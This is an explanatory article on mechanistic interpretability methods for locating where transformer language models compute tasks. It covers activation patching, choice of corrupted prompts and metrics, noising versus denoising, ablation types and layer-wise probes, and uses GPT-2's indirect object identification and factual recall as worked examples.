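# Finding where a language model computes a task: sweeps over layers and components, and close study of the important ones

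## The parts of a language model and what it means to locate a task

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. People specify how the model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, so nobody knows in advance which parts of the network recall a capital city or work out who received a gift. Locating a task means finding those parts. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour through its internal computation. Researchers usually measure the effect of every layer first, then of the smaller units inside the layers, and then study the few with large effects in detail.

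### How a transformer processes a prompt

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and much of this research still uses, splits "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" into 14 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. Rarer words take more than one token. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*).

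The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. A stack of layers refines these vectors. Any vector the model computes along the way is called an activation, and the running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of describing a transformer. In its account, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own.

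Each layer adds two things, an attention term and then a term from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. If xₙ is the stream on entering layer n, the update is:

mₙ = xₙ + Attentionₙ(xₙ)

xₙ₊₁ = mₙ + MLPₙ(mₙ)

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule in this form, leaving out the normalisation step that rescales the stream before each block. The MLP works on mₙ, which already includes what attention added in the same layer.

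The attention term is a sum over attention heads, which work in parallel. At a given token position, a head compares a vector computed there (the query) with vectors computed at that position and every earlier one (the keys). The comparison yields weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors (the values), multiplies the result by its own output matrix, and adds the product to the stream at the current position. Heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one token to another. For the prediction at the final "to" to depend on the names, some head has to move information about them to that position.

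An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by an input matrix and passes each entry of the result through a nonlinear function. Each resulting entry is a neuron. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the MLP adds up these vectors, each scaled by how active its neuron is. Elhage and colleagues say an MLP typically has four neurons per dimension of the stream, which makes 3,072 in each MLP of GPT-2 small.

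After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the stream at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, prints both for a close variant of the John and Mary sentence, in which John gives away a bottle of milk. "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%, while "John" gets 15.35 and 4.5%. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, so the gap of 2.74 here makes "Mary" about 15 times as likely as "John".

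Since the final stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the score for "Mary" as a contribution from the last token's embedding, plus one from every head and one from every MLP. Normalisation complicates this sum slightly because it divides by a quantity that depends on the whole stream, so researchers usually hold that divisor at its value from the actual run. A larger limitation is that the sum covers only direct contributions. A head that only supplies information to another head may contribute nothing directly to the score for "Mary" and still be indispensable.

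GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Papers generally number both from zero, so "head 9.6" is the seventh head in the tenth layer. Heads, MLPs and neurons are all components, parts of the model that a researcher can test separately. A sweep repeats one measurement over all the components of a given type, or over all layers, and plots the results together. Its size depends heavily on the type and on whether the researcher treats each token position separately:

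| What the sweep tests | Number in GPT-2 small | Tests on a 14-token prompt, position by position |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, once per layer | 12 | 168 |
| MLPs | 12 | 168 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 2,016 |
| Neurons | 36,864 | 516,096 |

GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards. GPT-2 XL, the largest model in its family, has 48 layers with 25 attention heads each, or 1,200 in total.

### Two tasks: the name and the landmark

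Much of the evidence about where a model computes a task comes from short prompts with a single correct next word. The John and Mary sentence is an example of indirect object identification, a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The first clause names two people, the second repeats one of them as the giver, and the model should continue with the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They also showed that the task can be solved by collecting the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for the task, made up of 26 attention heads and the connections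 between them.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task and reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. The difference from 99.3% is probably due to scoring, since the model can rank "Mary" above "John" but still rank "the" or "them" above both.

In the other prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", the next word should be "Paris". Researchers call this factual recall. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) made it a standard case and introduced causal tracing, a method for finding the activations that restore a fact after noise has removed it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts the Eiffel Tower case for GPT-J, a larger model than GPT-2 small.

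The prompts require the model to do different things. It has to select "Mary" from the sentence and carry it to the end, but "Paris" isn't in the prompt, so the model has to retrieve it from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe of a prompt similar to the landmark one that the activations hold several facts at once: that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a particular landmark, and that it states a location. If the model stops answering "Paris" when a researcher disables a component, the researcher may have disrupted any of these facts.

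### Three meanings of "where"

Locating a task in a language model can mean finding the layers where an observer can read the relevant information off the activations, the layers where that information affects the output, or the component that first computed it. These locations can differ because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues note.

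Suppose a head in layer 3 detects that "John" has occurred before and adds a vector encoding this to the residual stream at the second "John". No component uses it until a head in layer 8 moves it to the final position, where it lowers the score of "John". The repetition can be read from the stream at the second "John" after layer 3 and every later layer, but it is produced in layer 3 and first used in layer 8. All of these are correct answers to "where", and a plot of one is easy to mistake for a plot of another.

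Researchers also use different methods for each question. To find where information is readable, they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from one layer's activations, or apply the unembedding to an intermediate layer to see which token scores highest (the logit lens). To find where the model uses the information, they intervene, most often with activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures the change in output. To find which component produces the information, they must test the outputs of single heads, MLPs or neurons, because patching the stream doesn't separate their contributions. A stream vector copied at layer 7 includes the output of every earlier layer, so even if patching it has a strong effect, the producer could be in any of those layers.

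Lincroft and colleagues demonstrated both reading and intervening with one activation, taken from layer 20 at "Tower" in an Eiffel Tower prompt. The logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Patching the activation into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" was still enough to change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

Probing and patching can also disagree more sharply. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a counting task in vision transformers, which process image patches much as a language model processes tokens. In the middle layers, probes could barely recover the count from the patches that contained objects, yet patching the activations there changed the answer. In the last layers, probes recovered the count accurately from the same image patches, but patching their activations did not change the answer.

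*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a linear readout could recover a concept's category, and whether the directions the readout relied on controlled the model's word predictions. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B scored fairly high on both tests. For Qwen3 14B, the readout often worked reasonably well, but the directions had only weak control over the predictions.

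Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found something similar within single models. BAGEL and Janus-Pro both interpret and generate images, and the two functions leave different traces in the shared language network. Probes could read spatial information from the representations tied to interpreting images. Removing those representations did not selectively harm spatial reasoning about text, but removing a single direction tied to generating images did. Probes can still be useful, but a successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

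### Where the methods came from

Barez and colleagues trace research on the insides of neural networks back to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions particular network designs could represent. Early work on the insides of deep networks, in the 2010s, was largely manual. Researchers inspected neurons one by one and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Probing made the search systematic, and between about 2016 and 2019 it produced a large catalogue of what network activations contain.

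The best-known layer-by-layer study of that period is by Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. BERT was Google's language model of 2018. Tenney and colleagues froze its weights and trained probes on eight labelling tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). They measured location in two ways. One gave a probe access to all layers and recorded how much weight it learned to put on each. The other trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain:

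gain(n) = score with layers 0 to n − score with layers 0 to n−1

Both measures placed the tasks in the order of a traditional language-processing system, with parts of speech earliest, then phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. But they gave different layers for the tasks. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the gains for many tasks were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were mostly in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to easy examples that can be solved with shallow cues. The order is therefore a firmer result than any layer number, though it describes only where a probe can read the information. They noted that observing a pattern with a probe does not reveal how the model uses it.

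In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) tested what a model uses to produce its output. Their method comes from statistics, where it separates a drug's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate step, such as the aspirin patients take for a headache the drug caused. Vig and colleagues treated the components of GPT-2 as the intermediate steps and gender bias as the outcome. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" rose more than ninetyfold. To find how much of this change passes through one component, they kept the original prompt, set only that component to its value under the altered prompt, and recomputed the ratio.

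The attention-head experiment used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, and a heatmap showed the result for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. A few heads in the middle layers had larger effects than the rest. Changing 10 heads matched the effect of changing all 144, and the first six that the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5. An untrained copy of the model showed no such pattern. For neurons, tested on sentences about professions, the strongest effects came from the word embeddings and the first layer, with only a small rise in the middle layers. The two experiments used different sentences as well as different components, so their results do not conflict, but they do not identify a single layer where GPT-2 computes gender bias.

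### From a coarse scan to close study

Researchers still use the heatmap, but they first run a scan that needs less compute. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units such as the residual stream, moving to finer ones, and only then testing the connections between components. Larger units need far fewer patches. In the table of sweep sizes, covering every layer and position of the John and Mary prompt takes 168 patches for the stream and more than half a million for the neurons. Northeastern University's *Week 5*, a course page on causal localisation, similarly recommends finding the layers that matter, testing the heads and neurons inside them, and then adding token positions.

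Before the first scan, researchers guess what the model might be doing, write matched prompts to test the guess, and check that the model can do the task. After the scan, they study the important components closely. For example, the TransformerLens tutorial goes from layers to heads on the indirect-object task, finds that a handful of the 144 heads account for most of the direct effect on the answer, and then looks at which words those heads attend to. Attention from the final position to "Mary" suggests that a head is copying the name, but does not prove it, because by the later layers the residual stream at "Mary" may hold information that has little to do with that word.

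Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory sweeps, which patch one component at a time, from confirmatory experiments, which patch many at once to check whether a proposed circuit includes everything needed for the task. A sweep can find candidate components for such a circuit, but it can't show that the list is complete. If two components can each do the job alone, both may look unimportant when a researcher disables them one at a time.

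## Choosing the prompts, the metric and the replacement activations

Activation patching uses two prompts and three runs of the model. In one standard form, a researcher

1. runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves its activations;
2. runs it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and records the output;
3. runs it on the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one activation with the value saved from the clean run.

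If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris" in the third run, the replacement activation carried enough information about the landmark to change it. A sweep repeats only the third run, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 146 runs for each pair of prompts. Papers also call the prompt that supplies the activation the source or donor, and the prompt that receives it the destination, target or base.

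*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) was the first systematic comparison of ways to set up an activation patching experiment. Zhang and Nanda found that two reasonable set-ups can identify different layers and heads as important in the same model on the same task.

### What the corrupted prompt changes

Patching a component has no effect if its activation is the same on both prompts. A sweep can therefore locate only those parts of the model that respond to whatever differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with three pairs:

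| Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" | "The Louvre is in" | Where the model handles the landmark and retrieves its location |
| "The Colosseum is in" | "Il Colosseo è dentro" | Where it represents the language of the prompt |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" | "The Colosseum is in the country of" | Where it determines which fact about the landmark to give |

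The Italian prompt still names the Colosseum, so the components that retrieve its location may behave the same way in both runs, and a sweep would then miss them. Similarly, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that make the model answer with a country, because the answer to both prompts is a country.

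Some tasks need more than one kind of corrupted prompt. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and which letter goes with it. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) therefore used one corruption that swapped the correct letter and another that swapped the correct content. They remark that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

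Zhang and Nanda tried two corruptions of the John and Mary sentence on GPT-2 small. The first changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Patching then identified heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9 as helping the model. The second corruption replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names and left the later "John" unchanged. This time the helpful heads were 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, so only 9.9 appeared in both lists.

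The difference fits the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are its name movers, which copy a name to the output, and they respond most clearly when the names change. The other four heads help the model detect the repeated name and steer the name movers away from it, so they matter when the corruption changes which name is repeated. A researcher who used only one of these prompts would have missed a large part of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens where the task allows it.

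The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one matches a position in the other. For example, Zhang and Nanda paired "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that suitable pairs may be difficult or impossible to write for more general behaviours, and that someone must decide what information is relevant for each new task. Benchmarks can at least keep that decision the same for every method. The one behind *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) fixes a corrupted prompt for each example.

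Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small changes to the prompt during exploration, because small changes narrow down what each component responds to. To confirm a complete circuit, they recommend using a wider range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

### How to score a patched run

Researchers have to reduce the output of each patched run to a single number before they can plot a sweep. The simplest measure is the change in the probability of the right answer:

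effect = P(Paris) in the patched run − P(Paris) in the corrupted run

The logit difference compares the right answer with a chosen wrong one, here logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). Researchers usually rescale it so that 0 means no improvement on the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery of the clean result:

share restored = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 after patching one head. The share restored is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3), or 75%. If patching another head gave a logit difference of −4, the share would be −17%, because that head's clean activation would push the model further towards "Rome".

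The formula divides by the difference between the clean and corrupted scores, so it becomes unstable when that difference is small. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters in words, therefore kept only prompt pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5 and whose clean score was above zero.

A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the whole output distribution P with that of the clean run:

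KL(P clean ‖ P) = Σ P clean(t) × log [P clean(t) / P(t)]

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, so the effect of a patch is how much it reduces the divergence.

These measures can rank the same patches differently. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers in the example above, the probability of "Paris" would be 95% in the clean run, 5% in the corrupted run and 82% after the patch. The patch would then restore 85% of the gap in probability, compared with 75% of the gap in logit difference. A weaker patch that moved the logit difference to −1.5 would restore 25% of the gap in logit difference but only 15% of the gap in probability.

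Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so a probability plot tends to have sharper peaks than a logit plot. They plotted several metrics for one sweep over the layers of GPT-2 medium, using an Eiffel Tower prompt. Around layer 17, the logit difference rose modestly while the probability jumped. The rank of "Paris" among all tokens jumped earlier, around layer 15, and barely changed elsewhere. People who each saw only one of these curves could easily disagree about which layer was important.

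The metric also affects which token position looks important. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and compared the effects at the last token of the subject with those at its middle tokens. When they replaced the subject with a different subject, the last token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

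#### Components that work against the answer

Some heads lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two such heads, 10.7 and 11.10, in the John and Mary circuit and called them negative name movers. Using probability as the metric can make them easy to miss, because a probability can't fall below zero.

Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads, which put the cutoff for negative heads at −0.027. In the corrupted run, where "Mary" had replaced the second "John", the model gave the originally correct name an average probability of only 0.03, so even a head that reduced this to zero would barely pass the cutoff. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so the sweep missed it. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and they could detect neither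 negative head. They detected both heads under both corruptions when they used the logit difference, because it has no lower limit.

Another advantage of the logit difference on this task is that it leaves out any head that raises the score of every name equally, since that doesn't change the gap between "Mary" and "John". Zhang and Nanda consider this correct, because such a head does not help the model choose between the names.

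A patch can also improve the logit difference by damaging the model. In the corrupted run, the model strongly favours the wrong answer, and a patch that scrambles the computation until both answers are equally likely moves the difference from −3 to 0. The formula counts that as 50% restored, although the model is no closer to outputting "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the scores of the two answers separately. The KL divergence is less prone to this error because it penalises any departure from the clean output, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. They recommend computing several metrics, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

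### Denoising and noising

The experiments so far use denoising, which inserts clean activations into a corrupted run to test which ones are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising inserts corrupted activations into a clean run to test which of the original activations are necessary for the behaviour.

The two directions can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with a hypothetical circuit in which components A and B both feed into C, and only C affects the output directly. C needs both inputs in one version (A AND B) and only one in the other (A OR B).

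| Circuit | Denoising A or B alone | Noising A or B alone | Direction that finds A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | No effect, because the other input is still corrupted | Breaks the behaviour | Noising |
| C = A OR B | Restores the behaviour | No effect, because the other input still works | Denoising |

Patching C has an effect in all four cases. An imagined circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" makes the AND case more concrete. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Denoising the head does nothing if the word "Peace" is still corrupted. Denoising only the neuron restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects both words. A successful denoising patch may therefore reveal only the last step of a computation.

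In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for these structures in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. They classed a connection as AND if only noising found it, as OR if only denoising found it, and as additive if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in output. For AND connections, removing two had little more effect than removing one. For additive connections, removing two changed the output much more than removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, although this nearly follows from how they had sorted the connections. AND connections typically came from heads with different functions, and OR connections almost always came from heads with the same function, which fits the idea that heads joined by OR can substitute for each other.

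Real components need not fall neatly into either type. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat the gap between the two directions as a quantity to measure. If Y is the logit difference, the two effects of a component are:

denoising effect = Y(corrupted run with the clean activation) − Y(corrupted run)

noising effect = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with the corrupted activation)

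The denoising and noising effects are equal if the component contributes the same amount whatever the rest of the model is doing. Otherwise they differ by an interaction term, which can be positive or negative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Head 9.9, a name mover, had the largest denoising effect, 2.575, but its noising effect of 0.294 ranked twelfth. As in the OR circuit, its contribution was large when the rest of the model had no useful information and small when the rest was working normally.

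Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name had the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one did by denoising. Their output is useful only when later heads are also processing a repeated name, and these corrupted prompts don't contain one.

The choice between noising and denoising matters less when the two prompts are very similar. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the John and Mary sentences by swapping the names, the rankings from noising and denoising correlated at 0.919. With unrelated names the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium to 0.15. They proved an upper bound on the interaction term that shrinks as the clean and corrupted activations get closer. Most recent work on finding circuits uses noising alone, so it is likely to underrate components for which the model has a substitute.

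### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

A researcher who has no matched prompt can still remove a component's contribution by ablation. The model needs some value in place of the component's output, and there are three common choices:

- **Zero ablation** sets the output to zero.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to its average over a set of prompts.
- **Resampled ablation** sets it to the value it had on another prompt. Li and Janson draw that prompt at random from the same task, while Heimersheim and Nanda use the term for noising with a matched corrupted prompt.

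Setting a component's output to zero can remove more than its response to the prompt, because its normal output is not necessarily centred on zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a head's output as an average plus a deviation that depends on the prompt. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation also removes the average. Later layers may rely on that average as a constant, so removing it can disrupt them even if the head has nothing to do with the task.

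The average used in mean ablation depends on which prompts the researcher includes. In a set of John and Mary sentences, every prompt has a repeated name, so a head that only signals "there is a repeated name" has almost the same output on all of them. Replacing its output with the average over this set would leave that signal in place. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over sentences with three different names.

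Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement value can hurt performance. It deletes information that the model needs, which is what researchers want to measure. It can also insert misleading information, so that the model behaves as if it had read a different prompt or reaches a state that never occurred in training. To limit the second effect, they proposed optimal ablation, which sets the component to whatever constant does the least damage on the task. They then compared the methods for the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task:

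| Replacement value | Rank correlation with using a matched corrupted prompt | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of the damage under this method (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Random prompt from the task | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

All four methods remove all the information the component carried about the particular prompt. For the median component, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value rather than from losing that information. Finding the optimal constant takes more compute than the alternatives because it requires a separate optimisation for each component.

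The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on the units most involved in grammatical agreement. The resulting drops in accuracy correlated at 0.988 or higher in five of the seven model families it reports, including Llama and Mistral, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in those five families are very close to zero, so the two methods insert nearly the same value, while GPT-2's averages are often well away from zero. These results suggest that zero ablation is less of a problem in some newer models, but much of the field's work has been on GPT-2. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance dropped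 by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a smaller difference than the variation between samples of problems.

The choice of replacement activations matters more when a researcher replaces most of the model at once. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components it had identified as important for a prediction and replaced all the others. The model still made the same prediction in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, and in 3% when they were activations from other prompts. Zeros did better partly because they also removed the effect of components that had made the answer less likely.

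### Random noise against a matched prompt

Causal tracing, the method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, creates the corrupted run by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the prompt's subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", so it doesn't need a second prompt. The results suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-to-middle MLPs, at the last token of the subject.

Zhang and Nanda tested whether this result depended on the noise. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts, with the two prompts in each pair having the same length but different answers. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49% on these prompts. They corrupted each prompt in two ways, once with noise and once by replacing its subject with its partner's (token replacement). They then patched the MLPs at the last subject token, restoring five adjacent layers at a time; the original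 study had also restored windows of layers. With noise, the effect of patching had a clear peak around layer 16. With token replacement, the peak was barely noticeable, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

They did not conclude that the original peak was an illusion. Noise also does not always produce the sharper plot. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, token replacement gave peaks up to four times as high as noise did. The result shows that the height of a peak depends partly on the corruption, so plots made with different corruptions are hard to compare.

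On the John and Mary task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary", and patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time. Averaged over 500 prompts, the heads they detected were:

| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Token replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
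| Token replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Heads 5.5, 7.9 and 8.6 are listed as helpful in every row. With the logit difference, the results for the two corruptions differ only in head 3.0. With the other metrics, the sweeps that use noise miss heads 8.10 and 9.9. Every head in the table belongs to the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, but no row contains more than eight of them. Changing the set-up mostly changed which part of the circuit a sweep found.

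#### Evidence that noise disrupts the model

The entry for head 0.10 shows its effect in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by attending from the second "John" to the first and signaling the repetition. Zhang and Nanda found that this attention pattern largely disappeared under noise. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly.

They suspected that noise generally puts the model off distribution, meaning in a state unlike any that arose in training, and they checked this by looking at the name movers. On clean prompts these heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After token replacement they behaved the same way, but with the roles of the two names swapped. Under noise they split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. The noise had disturbed how the name movers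 operate as well as removing the information about which name was repeated.

Next, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the heads that tell the name movers which name to avoid. This raised the normalised logit difference to 1.04 after token replacement, slightly more than full recovery, but to only 0.49 after noise. A researcher relying on noise could underestimate the effect of these heads by about half, because restoring them can't repair the noise's other damage. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in one small model. They recommend token replacement wherever a suitable matched prompt exists. Heimersheim and Nanda add that results with noise depend on its strength. If the noise is slightly weaker than in the original study, the model can still produce the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore.

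A matched prompt reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Even if both prompts are ordinary sentences, the patched run combines activations from the two, and that combination may never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that patched representations often diverge from the model's natural ones across a wide range of methods. Some divergence is harmless, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) aims to build detectors for the kind that produces misleading results.

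### A current example: separating a condition from its answer

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, studied how models follow a rule given in the prompt, such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They wanted to know whether a given layer carries the truth of the condition or the word the model is about to output. An ordinary pair of prompts can't distinguish these, because changing the number from 7 to 3 makes the condition false and also changes the answer to "cat".

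They separated the two with prompts that swap the rule, so that a number greater than 5 calls for "cat". The run that receives the patch always has the original rule and, in the basic case, a number above 5, so its unpatched answer is "dog". The source prompts lead to different predictions:

| Source prompt | Condition | Source answer | Patched answer if the layer carries the condition | Patched answer if the layer carries the word |
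|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, low number | False | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, high number | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, low number | False | dog | cat | dog |

The two swapped-rule prompts give opposite results depending on whether the layer carries the condition or the word. In Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers, patches around layer 22 gave the result expected for the condition, and patches from layer 23 onwards gave the result expected for the word.

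Thavarasa and Sukumar also guarded against patches that merely damage the model. They counted a patch as a flip only if "dog" and "cat" together kept at least 30% of the probability. A patch that left "cat" with 3% and "dog" with 2% would not count, even though "cat" would be the more likely of the two. To test this rule, they replaced the activation with a random vector of the same size, which has no information about the task. These patches counted as flips only about 2% of the time. The cutoff is still a judgement, since a patch can pass it while 70% of the probability goes to other words.

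They fixed their thresholds before running the main experiment. They analysed a model in a given language only if it answered at least 85% of the unpatched prompts correctly, and they dropped an item if the model got any of its four prompts wrong. Without that last step, a source prompt labelled "cat" might supply activations from a run in which the model had answered "dog".

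## Reading each layer without changing it: probes, the logit lens and direct attribution

Activation patching needs a second prompt and a new run for every activation it tests. Probes, the logit lens and direct logit attribution need only the activations from ordinary runs. Direct logit attribution measures how much each component adds directly to the score of an answer. Researchers often use these three methods to choose what to patch.

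### Probes

A layer-wise probe sweep freezes the model and trains a separate classifier on the activations of each layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* used one of the simplest kinds to test whether models represent how often a letter occurs in a word. For the activation h at the word's last token, the probe computes

z = W h

where W has one row for each possible count, and the row with the highest score is the probe's answer. Training adjusts only W. The researchers set aside 15% of the words for the final test, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising "apple" and recalling its count from training. When asked directly, the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing, yet probes could read letter counts from their early and middle layers.

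Where the same words occur in training and test data, researchers need another way to detect memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training a second probe to predict it from the same activations. The labels have nothing to do with language, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. They called the gap between the two scores selectivity:

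selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP | First | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The MLP probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The control also changes which layer looks better. The first layer has slightly higher accuracy than the other but clearly lower selectivity, perhaps because a probe can identify the word more easily there.

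*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of these control tasks. Each word always has the same label in a control task, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb. The best possible control probe is therefore a lookup table that guesses the most common label for any unfamiliar word. Selectivity detects that shortcut, but a probe may use others.

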